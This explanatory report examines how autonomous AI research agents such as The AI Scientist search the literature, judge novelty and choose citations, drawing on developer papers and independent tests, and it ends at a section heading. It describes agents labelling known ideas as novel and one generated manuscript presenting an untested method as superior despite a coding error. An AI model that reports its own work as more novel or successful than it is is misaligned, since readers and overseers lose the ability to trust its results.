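# How well autonomous AI research agents review the literature: search, citations and the measures used to judge them

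## What a literature review is for and how a research agent writes one

A literature review describes what researchers have already published on a question. Most scientific papers contain a short one, and some publications consist entirely of one. Since 2024, developers have built AI systems that take a research project from idea to finished manuscript, including the literature review, with little or no human help. These systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and code and operate other software. If the review misses earlier work, the system may repeat that work and present the result as a discovery, so the quality of the review affects the rest of the paper.

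### What the review does inside a paper

Computer scientists call the review inside a paper the related-work section. Researchers in other fields may call it the "literature review", according to *Automatic Related Work Generation* (2022).

Part of the purpose of a literature review is to show readers which ideas are the authors' own and which came from others. Authors who work with a language model may not know this themselves. In 2025 the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked OpenAI's GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. After some false starts, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. A new query to GPT-5 Pro then found Alon's paper. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a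 collection of case reports, includes their account.

The section also has to support the claim that the work is new. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025), a guide for researchers, treats this as the section's main use and advises researchers to discuss most of the closely related studies and state how their own differs from them or extends them. Human authors, too, can wrongly claim that their work is new. In 1994 the nutrition scholar Mary Tai published a method for estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into simple polygons and adding up their areas. It was the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE, and neither the reviewers nor the journal's editor noticed.

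A literature review also identifies the existing methods that a new method should be compared against. If the review misses the best one, the experiments will not include it, and the new method may look better than it is. A missing comparison can therefore undermine the paper's conclusions, while a missing background citation is usually a minor flaw. Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), automatically sorts citations into background information, use of methods and comparison of results.

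Surveys and systematic reviews are longer than related-work sections and have different aims. A survey is a stand-alone article meant to map a field, usually without a new method to defend. A systematic review is stricter, and *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Briscoe, Bethel and Rogers, 2019) describes its aim as identifying, appraising and synthesizing all the evidence relevant to a research question, with a search that other people can repeat. A related-work section can leave out most of a field and still be adequate, as long as it includes the most closely competing work. The same reference list may therefore pass by one standard and fail by another, which matters when interpreting an AI system's test score.

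### What counts as a research agent

Definitions of an autonomous research agent differ. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count any LLM-driven system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage, even if it only proposes ideas. Judging whole papers requires a narrower definition: an AI system that carries out several stages of research by itself, usually from idea to finished paper. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses a still stricter definition, reserving the name "AI Scientist" for systems that also run experiments and revise their hypotheses in light of the results. One of the first paper-writing agents, from 2024, is called The AI Scientist, but King discusses it under "agentic scientific systems".

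Deep-research tools are similar to research agents. These commercial assistants plan many web searches and write a report with citations, but they do not go on to run experiments and write a paper.

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides automated research into six stages and puts literature review first, before idea generation. But Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that more of them cover experiments and analysis than cover literature review. Only nine of the 24 report any method for checking whether an idea is new.

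### From query to draft

Details vary between systems, but a typical agent goes through much the same steps, and each step has its own way of failing.

The agent begins by writing search queries, often a few short phrases from its own description of the idea. These phrases will not match an earlier paper that describes the same idea in other terms.

The agent sends the queries to a scholarly index, a database of papers that software can search. No index holds every paper. In November 2018, Briscoe searched for articles citing one study and found 29 in Web of Science, 37 in Scopus and 65 in Google Scholar. Access can also be a problem. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AI tools search for articles on a weather pattern and ran into paywalls, websites that block automated visitors, and older articles that exist online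 only as scanned images.

The search returns a ranked list of papers, which the agent has to filter. Tie and colleagues describe the more careful designs, which combine a score for matching words with a score for similar meaning, then have another model re-rank the best candidates. A simpler agent keeps the first few results. Either design can miss a relevant paper far down the list, and an LLM that judges relevance from titles may include papers that only sound relevant.

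The agent then reads the papers' abstracts or full texts. An abstract gives the main result but leaves out most of the conditions attached to it. Full texts include those conditions, but models handle full texts less reliably. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark on which accuracy in grounding statements in evidence dropped from 92.9% with abstracts to 83.8% with full texts.

The agent must also choose which papers to cite, and it may drop one it should have kept. It must write the bibliography entries too, and if the language model fills these in from memory, some may be hallucinated references, which match no real publication. The agent often uses the same search results for the novelty check, the step in which it decides whether its idea is new. If the search returns nothing, the agent can't tell from the empty list whether nobody has done the work or the query was bad.

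The agent drafts the review last. The easy way is to write a sentence or two about each paper in turn. To discourage this, the prompt in *Select, Read, and Write* (2025), a system that works from full texts, instructs the model to explain the connections between papers instead of summarizing each one separately. Asking for connections is also risky. Ding and colleagues warn of confident syntheses that merge several papers into a claim none of them makes.

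Some agents repeat these steps. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research tools, describes a common loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, in which what the agent has read changes what it searches for next. This lets the agent try again after a bad query. But the review comes early in the project, so if the agent misses a competing method, it will still be unaware of that method when it develops the idea, writes the paper and answers the reviewers.

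### Three ways to search

In 1961 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked a question about entire functions, which are smooth everywhere in the complex plane. He wanted to know whether every entire function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every λ > 0. An online database of Erdős's problems, where it is number 515, still listed the question as open in 2025, although a 1984 paper had settled it.

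That paper deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. If f is entire, log|f| is subharmonic, so one can set F = λ log|f|, and e^(−F) becomes 1/|f|^λ. A mathematician who sees the paper and the problem side by side can connect them in one line. Finding the paper is harder, because it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.

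Keyword search matches the words of a query against the words in an index. A query with "Erdős" and "entire function" matches little here, and the problem's most distinctive feature, the integral, is hard to type into a search box.

Semantic search matches texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and the search returns the papers nearest to the query. This lets it match different words for the same thing. It might have worked for problem 515, but a theorem links the two phrases in this case, and an embedding may or may not reflect it.

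Citation-graph search follows citations between papers, regardless of their wording. It starts from a few known papers, the "seed references" in *Using citation tracking for systematic literature searching*, and goes backward through their reference lists or forward to later papers that cite them. Briscoe and colleagues report that this is particularly effective where researchers have described a concept inconsistently or changed its name over time. Of the 198 medical reviews they analysed, 172 reported searching backward and only 18 forward, although only forward searching leads to newer work. The method can find a paper only if a chain of citations connects it to the starting papers. Since the 1984 paper does not mention Erdős, a forward search from his article cannot lead directly to it. A 256-page survey from 2018 notes the connection on page 27, and an agent that started from the survey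 could have followed the reference back.

GPT-5 found the 1984 paper when it was given the problem and told to search the internet. It also helped the researchers check whether the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where f is zero and the logarithm drops to minus infinity. So a capable model can get past a difference in vocabulary if it reads what it finds and reasons about it. An agent that sends one query and keeps the top results doesn't get this benefit, whatever model it runs on.

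### What an index returns

Semantic Scholar is a good example of what an agent has to work with. Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, counted 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links in it. For a given paper, the platform can supply the title, authors, year, venue, citation links, a one-line machine summary, an embedding and, where the licence allows, the abstract. Ai2's tutorial, *Semantic Scholar API*, shows how a program queries it. The standard search matches keywords, a trained model ranks the results, and the program sets how many to take. In one example, the word "halloween" matches 3,063 papers and the program requests three.

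The bulk version of the search matches words only in titles and abstracts, and Kinney and colleagues computed the embeddings from titles and abstracts too. Switching from keyword to semantic search therefore does not by itself let an agent search the rest of a paper. In early 2023 the platform had full text for only about 810,000 of 9.7 million computer science papers, roughly one in twelve.

Searching full texts can return far more results than searching titles, abstracts and keywords. Al Kalbani and colleagues searched for "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe, and got 11 results from Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 from Google Scholar, which covers full texts. Many full-text matches mention the subject only in passing, as do 84 of the 102 articles in the human-written review that served as their benchmark.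 But a passing remark is sometimes what a researcher needs. The answer to another Erdős problem, number 1043, is in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and a published review of that paper overlooked it.

Newer tools use both keyword and semantic search. Asta, a research assistant that Ai2 launched in August 2025, runs a keyword search over about 108 million abstracts and a semantic search over short passages from more than 12 million open-access full texts, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026).

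### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well an agent searched, researchers compare its references with a standard list, often the references that human experts chose for the same topic. Precision is the share of the agent's references that appear on the list. Recall is the share of the list that the agent found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

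Suppose the list has 20 relevant papers, and the agent cites five papers, four of which are on it. Precision is 4/5, or 80%. Recall is 4/20, or 20%. F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32, or 32%. An ordinary average would be 50%, which overstates the performance of an agent that missed 16 of the 20 papers. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays closer to the lower figure. If the agent instead cites 50 papers, ten of which are on the list, recall rises to 50%, precision falls to 20%, and F1 drops to about 29%.

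Real agents show the same trade-off. On *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares the papers an agent finds with those cited by experts, the best of seven deep-research agents had a recall of 20.92% and an F1 of 24.41%. In a re-test with three newer agents, the best recall was 25.14%, but they improved recall mainly by listing more papers, and none had an F1 above 19.74%.

The standard list reflects the experts' judgement, so an agent loses precision when it cites a relevant paper they overlooked. All three measures assess only the reference list, so an agent could score well on them while misreporting every paper it cites. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore tested finding, interpreting and synthesizing separately.

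A machine-written review thus raises three questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Did the agent find the literature? Does each source it cites exist and support the sentence that cites it? Did the agent synthesize the papers, relating them to one another so that a reader learns what is known, what is in dispute and what is missing?

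## 2024 to 2025: how the first end-to-end agents searched for papers and chose citations

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI, with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, released The AI Scientist, a system that wrote complete machine-learning papers for about $15 each. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *The AI Scientist*. They also released the code and prompts, so outsiders can see how it searched for earlier research.

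The first version proposes changes to a template, a small working program such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. It searches the literature once after it has an idea, to check whether the idea is new, and again near the end, to find references for the paper. All the experiments run between the two searches, so if the second search finds a rival method that the first missed, it is too late for the system to test against it.

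### The novelty check

When proposing an idea, the language model has the template and its own earlier ideas, but no papers. It scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, so its first novelty score comes from memory alone. It gets access to Semantic Scholar only after this scoring, for up to ten rounds.

In each round, the model rereads the idea and the results of its last query, writes brief reasoning, and either sends another query or gives a verdict. Each query returns at most ten papers with their abstracts. The first round has no results, so even a verdict in the tenth round rests on at most 90 abstracts from nine queries. The model can stop earlier, since its instructions call for "sufficient searching" but set no minimum.

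Lu and colleagues tell the model to be a harsh critic of each idea. It should reject the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly, and call the idea novel if it has searched enough and found none. The system discards the ideas that fail and takes the rest forward to experiments.

The later *Nature* paper *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the discarded ideas as having "high semantic similarity" to existing work. In the published prompts, the language model judges this similarity after reading abstracts, so the phrase does not refer to semantic search. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) classes the retrieval as keyword-based and warns that it may miss relevant papers.

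Lu and colleagues ran the system with four language models on three topics, and the models labeled 515 of the 616 ideas (84%) "novel". The share was 95% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 70% for Llama 3.1. Lu and colleagues warn that these rates are hard to compare because each model judged its own ideas. The rates also don't show how many of the labels were right.

At least one "novel" label looks doubtful. In a run on "grokking", the sudden late jump in a neural network's accuracy on unseen data, the first idea was a seed that the researchers had supplied as a basic example. It proposed changing the batch size, the number of training examples a network processes at once, during training. The check marked the idea as novel even though its novelty score was only 4 out of 10.

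### How a query can miss a known technique

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper the system wrote, shows how this can happen. It is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It proposes splitting the network into two parallel branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail, and learning how much weight to give each branch at each step. The system's model rated the idea 8 out of 10 for novelty, and the check marked it as novel.

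Lu and colleagues, who have published on diffusion models, recognized that the network resembles a mixture of experts. In that design, several sub-networks process the same input and a small gating network sets the weight of each one's output. The design was already the subject of a 2012 survey, "Twenty years of mixture of experts".

Lu and colleagues don't print the queries for this idea, but suppose the model built one from its own title, such as "adaptive dual-scale denoising diffusion". The title of the 2012 survey shares no word with that query. A keyword search would instead return some of the many papers about denoising and diffusion, and the model would receive only ten. Rewording the query as "two-branch network with learned weighting" would not help much without the words "mixture", "experts" and "gating". The query "mixture of experts diffusion" would probably work, but the model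 could write it only if it had already identified the resemblance that the search was supposed to reveal.

The system had those words available. Another paper that it generated from the same diffusion template has "Dual-expert Denoising" in its title.

Reading only abstracts can also hide overlap with earlier work. Suppose an earlier diffusion paper used the same two weighted branches but described them only in its methods section, while its abstract reported better images. A search of titles and abstracts would be unlikely to rank that paper highly for a query about branches. Even if the paper reached the top ten, the model would find no overlap in its abstract. The full text would show the overlap, but the novelty check has no step for opening it.

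Calling the dual-scale idea "novel" may still be defensible. Lu and colleagues knew of earlier work with the same aim on more complex data, but as far as they knew, few researchers had studied the approach on simple two-dimensional data. The paper's explanation is harder to defend. It credited the improvement to separating global and local features, but Lu and colleagues thought a supervisor might reasonably send the system back to study mixtures of experts instead.

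### Choosing the citations

The second search starts when the paper is nearly finished. By then Aider, a coding assistant that edits the files, has written every section except related work, for which it has only sketched a plan. The search then runs for up to 20 citation rounds. *perform writeup*, a public and slightly modified copy of the code, shows what happens in each round.

The model first reads the whole draft and picks the most important missing citation. It then writes a search query and describes the edit, including the proposed text and where to put it, before seeing any search results.

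The program then sends the query to Semantic Scholar and shows the model the top ten results, each with its title, authors, venue, year and abstract. The model chooses the paper that fits best, but it may choose several or none. It can also revise the proposed sentence. The program copies the bibliography entry from Semantic Scholar, and Aider adds the citation to the text.

Copying the entry is a sensible way to guard against hallucinated references, but it does less to ensure that the source supports the sentence that cites it. The model works only from the abstract, and no later step compares the sentence with the paper.

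The loop ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the model replies that it needs no more citations. A round that finds nothing suitable still counts towards the 20. The next round then starts with an unchanged draft and an empty message history, so the model may send the same failed query again.

In both searches, the developers advise the model that a query works best if it can recall the paper's exact name or its authors. Their example query is "attention is all you need", the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture used in today's language models. This advice is good for retrieving a paper the model already knows, but much less useful for finding out whether an unknown paper exists. A model also can't recall the title of anything published after its training data ends.

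The instructions for the related-work section ask the model to compare and contrast, and warn that describing other papers is not enough. But the model looks for one missing citation at a time, which lends itself to a sentence or two per paper. The *Nature* article describes the section as built by "generating summaries for each cited paper".

The dual-scale paper had nine references. Lu and colleagues praised two of them as very relevant comparisons but listed the small bibliography among the paper's faults. Two of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues selected for discussion had no related-work section at all, and they suggested running the write-up again to fix this. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system independently in early 2025 and found about five references per paper.

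According to a copy of the project's instructions, *AI Scientist*, users who have problems with Semantic Scholar can skip the system's literature search and citation phases.

### What version 2 changed

Version 2 came out in April 2025 and no longer needs a code template. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) moved the first search earlier, into idea generation, so the model can query Semantic Scholar while it is still forming a proposal and revise the proposal based on the results. If the query finds an overlapping paper, the model can now use it to improve the idea, whereas in version 1 such a paper could only eliminate the idea.

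Version 1 filled in the paper section by section. In version 2, a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the whole manuscript in one pass and then revises it.

The 20-round citation scan remained but moved. According to a trace of the code in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, from the newsletter codepointer, the program gathers citations after the experiments and before the write-up. The model therefore has no draft to check for statements that need a source. The *Nature* article describes the scan as a comparison with the generated manuscript, which better matches the code of version 1.

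Yamada and colleagues, who developed version 2, reported that it occasionally introduced inaccuracies in citations, which they likened to the hallucinations of language models. According to codepointer, however, the system's structure prevents hallucinated citations.

The researchers also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. One scored 6.33 out of 10 on average, high enough for acceptance. The three papers were not typical of the system's output, because the researchers chose three of about forty ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each.

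Even so, the successful paper tests a type of neural network called an LSTM without citing the 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that introduced LSTMs. It cites general textbooks instead. The workshop's reviewers wanted a clearer reason why the proposed method should work and suggested adding related work as one way to give it, but they still recommended acceptance. Obvious gaps in a bibliography evidently did not prevent acceptance at this workshop, which takes about 70% of submissions. Researchers did not measure version 2's citation counts on a large set of papers until April 2026.

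### Other early designs

*CycleResearcher* (November 2024) describes a system that takes a ready-made reference list as input instead of searching for papers. It has two trained models, one that writes papers and one that imitates peer review, and the reviews are used to train the writer further. In these simulated reviews, the papers approached the quality of human preprints. That result may indicate how well the system writes, but it is not evidence that the system can find literature, because the references were supplied. If the list omits a competing method, the system cannot search for it.

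Agent Laboratory, from January 2025, reviews the literature in a separate phase before any experiment. A person supplies the research idea, and a language model in the role of a PhD student searches the preprint server arXiv. The model can retrieve the abstracts of the top 20 papers for a query, open a paper's full text, or add a paper to the collection (*Agent Laboratory*, 2025). It repeats these steps to refine the selection, judging each paper by its content. The system then passes the collection to the later stages.

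This design removes several weaknesses of The AI Scientist. The model sees twice as many results per query, can check a method that the abstract leaves out, and collects its sources before planning the experiments. But it searches only one preprint server, so it will miss work that appeared only in journals or books. The phase also gathers references for an idea that a person has already chosen, so the agent doesn't decide whether to pursue it. In the fully autonomous mode, which *AgentRxiv* (2025) later used for its experiments, no person checks the collection along the way.

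ResearchAgent (2024) starts from connections between papers. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), it generates ideas using academic graphs and a store of scientific concepts, then refines them with feedback from reviewing models. Graphs can lead to related papers that use different words, which The AI Scientist's queries are worst at finding. ResearchAgent does not run the experiments or write the paper.

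### What the builders claimed and admitted

In its August 2024 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that it let the system search Semantic Scholar "to make sure its idea is novel", but ten keyword queries can't guarantee novelty. The announcement's list of shortcomings includes unreadable plots, faulty code, unfair comparisons and errors with numbers, but not the literature search.

Lu and colleagues were franker in the technical paper, where they wrote that the system "sometimes struggles to find and cite the most relevant papers" and that language models can overestimate how novel an idea is. They found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. They advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take the scientific content at face value.

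By March 2026 the emphasis had shifted. The limitations section of the *Nature* article includes underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and "inaccurate citations", but not failure to find relevant papers. Lu and colleagues do warn that automated research in general could reuse other people's ideas without proper credit. Missing a relevant paper can lead to this, and is harder to detect than an inaccurate citation because a reader can look up a citation but has to know the field to notice that one is missing.

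Sakana AI wrote in its announcement of the article that the system "searches for and reads the relevant literature". The article describes database queries and summaries of the papers cited, but no step in which the system opens a full text.

### Would a better language model fix it?

Some of these limits come from the program that runs the language model. Without changing the model, a developer could show it more than ten results, allow more rounds, record failed queries or add access to full texts. A better model would not remove these limits, although it might work around some of them by choosing better queries.

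Other failures are harder to blame on the program. The dual-scale paper had nine references after a process that allowed 20 rounds, so unless more than half of the rounds failed, the model stopped searching for citations well before the limit. The missing LSTM paper is a clearer case because it is one of the best-known papers in the field, and the developers recommended searching by remembered title, which here is just "Long short-term memory". The model most likely never searched for the paper or did not select it from the results, and more rounds or full texts would not have changed that.

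Query wording depends partly on the program and partly on the model. The program searches by keyword, so the results depend on whether the model thinks of the right terms. A stronger model might recognize that its own design is a mixture of experts and search for that term. A good semantic index might let even a weaker model find the relevant papers without knowing the term.

The *Nature* article reports that papers improved as the underlying models did, as measured by Lu and colleagues' Automated Reviewer, a language model that scores papers using a conference's guidelines. It agrees with human accept-or-reject decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But it sees only the manuscript and the guidelines and does not search the literature, so it can identify a missing paper only if its underlying model can recall that paper. Higher scores from such a reviewer are therefore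 weak evidence that newer models search the literature better. An earlier version of the reviewer listed five weaknesses in the dual-scale paper without mentioning its nine-item bibliography. It also gave a paper with no related-work section 5 out of 10, the joint highest score among the ten selected papers.

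## Early 2025: independent tests find keyword search and about five references per paper

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart, who had no part in building The AI Scientist, published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. As far as they knew, it was the first systematic evaluation based on running the system. They noted that the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had not tried it and had relied on Sakana AI's own information.

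Joeran Beel, of the University of Siegen in Germany, and Min-Yen Kan, of the National University of Singapore, work on information retrieval, the study of search systems. Moritz Baumgart, then a third-year bachelor's student at Siegen, handled the installation and coding and ran the experiments. The collaboration grew out of Beel's visit to Kan's research group, WING, in October 2024, according to the group's web page *Assessing the AI Scientist*, so the runs probably date from the following few months. Beel and colleagues later published the study, with the same figures, in the information-retrieval publication *SIGIR Forum*.

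### One topic, one dataset, twelve ideas

The system needed a template program in a special format, which took about 15 hours to write. Beel and colleagues had expected to give it only a prompt. Their topic was green recommender systems, which suggest films or products while using less energy. The program used matrix factorization, a simple method that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from them. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 film ratings.

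The system also requires seed ideas, and the researchers supplied two that already existed. One was to adapt the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The other was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel and several co-authors had introduced in 2024. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into k parts, called folds, and trains the model k times, each time holding back a different fold for testing. E-fold cross-validation adjusts the number of folds to save energy.

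The language model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, generated ten more ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system wrote manuscripts about the other seven. The fees came to $42, or $6 per manuscript. People, mainly a student, also spent about 25 hours on the work, not counting installation.

### Every idea passed the novelty check

The system labeled all twelve ideas novel, but Beel and colleagues identify four as already known: the two seeds, hybrid matrix factorization, and micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is a standard training method that adjusts a model after every example or every few examples, and micro-batching means processing the examples in small groups.

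They are less definite about the other eight. They write that some may be new within recommender systems, but many just apply an existing technique, such as pruning, to matrix factorization. They don't report a literature search for each idea. The study therefore shows that four of the twelve labels were wrong, and there could be more.

The seeds were a useful test because the researchers knew in advance that they were not novel. Beel had even helped write the earlier papers on e-fold cross-validation.

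Beel and colleagues use micro-batching as the example in their abstract, but its experiment was one of the five that failed, as was the one on hybrid matrix factorization. The system never wrote a paper claiming either technique as its own, so the mistakes only wasted some computing time. Nothing in the novelty check would have prevented such a paper, though.

Beel and colleagues think the wrong labels probably result from "keyword matching rather than any deeper synthesis of research". This is plausible for micro-batching. The 2018 paper they cite to show that the technique is known has "mini-batching" in its title, so a search for "micro-batching" might well miss it. But the model could also have found papers on the technique and still approved the idea. The idea's full title was "Micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD", and the model is instructed to reject an idea only if an earlier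 paper overlaps with it significantly. A general paper about batches contains little about energy. A better search would not settle whether using a known technique for a new purpose counts as novel, because that is a matter of judgment.

The novelty check does not approve everything. Beel and colleagues saw it reject some ideas in earlier trial runs. But it was also lenient in the developers' own tests, where Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o labeled 41 of 51 ideas about diffusion models novel. At that rate, twelve approvals in a row would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is somewhat unusual but consistent with a lenient check.

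### Few references, and mostly old ones

The seven manuscripts were six to eight pages long and had 34 references in total, with a median of five per paper and a range of two to nine. The system had up to 20 citation rounds per paper, or 140 in total, to find them.

Only five of the 34 references were from 2020 or later. Some old references are appropriate because matrix factorization is an old technique, but energy use in recommender systems is a recent concern. The developers' advice to search for titles the model can recall may partly explain the shortage of recent references, because a model recalls famous works best, and works take years to become famous. The language model's age is unlikely to be the cause, as a model from 2024 was trained on plenty of papers from after 2020.

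The manuscripts often cited general works such as *Deep Learning*, the textbook by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors. Beel and colleagues take this as a sign of weak retrieval, but some of these references may have come from Sakana AI's default document templates, which the team used unchanged. They do not report which references came from the search.

They judged the related-work sections particularly poor in all seven manuscripts, with citations that were often irrelevant. The choice of references matters more than the number, because a short paper could still cover its closest competitors with five well-chosen references, which these papers did not do.

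The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, most often because they used a single small dataset, which the researchers had chosen. It missed all the problems that Beel and colleagues considered truly serious. Its rejections are weak evidence of poor quality, since it also rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, half of which a conference had accepted.

### How the system missed papers with its own title phrase

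The e-fold manuscript cited none of the existing papers on e-fold cross-validation, although they used exactly that term and were in Semantic Scholar. Beel and colleagues' explanation does not fit this result, because the usual weakness of keyword search is missing papers that use different words, which was not the problem here. Something else must have gone wrong in both the novelty check and the search for citations.

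The model may never have searched for "e-fold cross-validation". This seems quite likely in the second search, because the idea had already passed the novelty check. Once the idea was labelled new, the model would search for sources on k-fold cross-validation or recommender systems, not for papers on e-fold cross-validation. If so, the wrong label led to both the false claim and the missing citations.

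This can't explain the novelty check, which is meant to look for earlier versions of the idea. The obvious query is the idea's title, "E-Fold Cross-Validation for Model Performance Estimation", but its hyphens may make the search fail. A copy of Semantic Scholar's technical specification, posted online by alexandreteles in *Semantic Scholar API (Academic Graph)*, warns under author searches that hyphenated query terms return no matches and that users should replace the hyphen with a space. Aident also tells users to replace hyphens with spaces in paper searches. If the rule already applied when Baumgart ran the system, a query for "e-fold cross-validation" could have returned an empty list, which the model would have treated as evidence that nobody had done the work.

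Beel and colleagues say the papers were available, and as evidence they link to a search on Semantic Scholar's website. The search shows that the index contained the papers, but not that the system's query would have returned them, because the system uses the API, not the website.

Hyphens could have affected other ideas too, since eight of the twelve titles contain at least one, including "Micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD". But hyphens cannot explain every error. The system also labeled "Hybrid matrix factorization" and "Adaptive Learning Rates for SGD" novel, though both ideas were known and neither title has a hyphen.

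Replacing the hyphens with spaces might not have been enough either. The query would then be "e fold cross validation", which differs by a single letter from "k fold cross validation", one of the most common phrases in machine learning. The model receives only ten results per query, and papers that merely used k-fold cross-validation could easily have filled all ten. So the term was unusually hard to search for, even though it was an exact match.

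It's also possible that the search found an abstract about e-fold cross-validation but the model rated the overlap as insignificant, perhaps because the paper dealt with a different kind of data. In that case, improving the search would not have helped.

The published results don't show which of these things happened, but a record of each query, the papers it returned and the model's reasons would. Beel and colleagues recommend that AI-generated studies come with detailed logs, including the prompts and the abandoned runs. The e-fold case weakens their narrow criticism about keywords more than their broader one, that the system does not synthesize what it reads.

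Missing those papers also made it harder for the system to interpret its own experiment. The plan was to test e-fold cross-validation with two, three, four and five folds, but a coding error kept the number at two. The system also did not rerun ordinary k-fold cross-validation for comparison. The manuscript still presented e-fold as the better method. Beel and colleagues, citing the earlier e-fold papers, call this outcome impossible because the e-fold version is designed to save energy and can at best match the original's performance. Reading those papers would at least have given the system a reason to distrust its result.

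### A student repeats the test

In July 2025, Artur Papoyan, a student at the University of Siegen, reported a reproduction. Papoyan, in *AI Scientist in Practice*, used the same version of GPT-4o, the same dataset and the same kind of starting program, again with the goal of saving energy. He asked for five new ideas instead of ten. The results were similar:

| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
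| Failed experiments | 5 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Finished manuscripts | 7 | 5 |
| Ideas labeled novel | 12 of 12 | 4 of 5 |
| Median references per paper | 5 | 4 |
| Range | 2 to 9 | 4 to 7 |
| References from 2020 or later | 5 of 34 | none |

Papoyan considered all five ideas already known, so four of the five labels were wrong. He relied on a general understanding of machine learning and did not systematically compare the ideas with the literature. The ideas do sound familiar. One was to stop training when the average improvement over several rounds becomes too small, and another was to test different batch sizes. Two of the five manuscripts had much the same idea, simplifying the model with L1 regularization, and tested it on the same film ratings.

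He concludes from the wrong labels that the system does only a simple keyword search. The system's code shows that it does search by keyword, but the labels alone can't establish that, because a system with excellent search and poor judgment could make the same four mistakes.

The related-work sections briefly summarized earlier research without comparing it in detail with the new method. The manuscript on batch sizes cited the transformer paper, "Attention is all you need", which is unrelated to the subject. The model may have copied the example query in its instructions, though Papoyan does not trace the citation's source.

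The abstract and body of his report are inconsistent in places. In the abstract, he writes that all the citations date from before 2019, but in the body he counts two from 2019. He also writes in the abstract that the system repeatedly labeled micro-batching as novel, but in the body micro-batching appears only as an example from the original study. The closest match among his own manuscripts is the one on batch sizes. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but the micro-batching claim should not count as a second observation of that mistake.

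The reproduction was also not fully independent, because Papoyan did it for a machine-learning course taught by Beel and a colleague. He installed the system on another computer and got similar bibliographies, which shows that the first result was not a fluke of one run. He used the same topic, dataset and language model, so we can't tell whether the result depends on any of them.

### How much twelve manuscripts can show

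The two tests produced twelve finished manuscripts, and none had more than nine references. If the system gave at least half of its papers ten or more references in this setup, the chance of twelve in a row with fewer than ten would be at most 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. This calculation treats the papers as independent, which they are not, because they share a model and a starting program. Even so, the system clearly cited very little under these conditions. The median of five is much less certain, and a few more papers could easily have moved it to four or seven.

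There is some evidence that the problem was not limited to recommender systems. The developers' dual-scale paper, which was generated with a different language model and on a different topic, has nine references. That only equals the longest bibliography in the Siegen tests, even though the developers had picked the paper as a showcase.

The evidence on the system's novelty check is weaker. Between them, Beel and colleagues and Papoyan identified nine known ideas, and the system labeled eight of them novel. That is a bad score, but neither test included ideas that experts had confirmed to be new, so the results don't show whether the check can distinguish new ideas from old ones at all, or how often a "novel" label is right.

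The starting program probably also made the system more likely to propose known ideas. It was a small implementation of a simple, well-studied method, and the system could only propose changes to it. Researchers have had many years to try the obvious changes. In a less studied area, more of the ideas might have been new, and the same lenient check would have looked more accurate.

GPT-4o was also not the best model available. Lu and colleagues compared four models and found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 consistently produced the best papers, with GPT-4o second. GPT-4o completed 16 papers on diffusion models from 51 ideas, and Claude completed 38. Lu and colleagues do not report citation counts for each model, so it is unclear whether Claude would also have cited more papers.

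Beel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of one dataset, one research area, one template and fixed seed ideas may limit how far the findings generalize. They tested only The AI Scientist, because of its bold claims and the attention it had received. The figure of five references therefore describes one version of one agent, although later writers have applied it to research agents in general.

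Neither test compared the bibliographies with those of similar papers by human authors. Most researchers would agree that five references is too few for a machine-learning paper, but counting the system's references can't show how far it fell short or which important papers it left out.

### Technical hurdles or fundamental barriers
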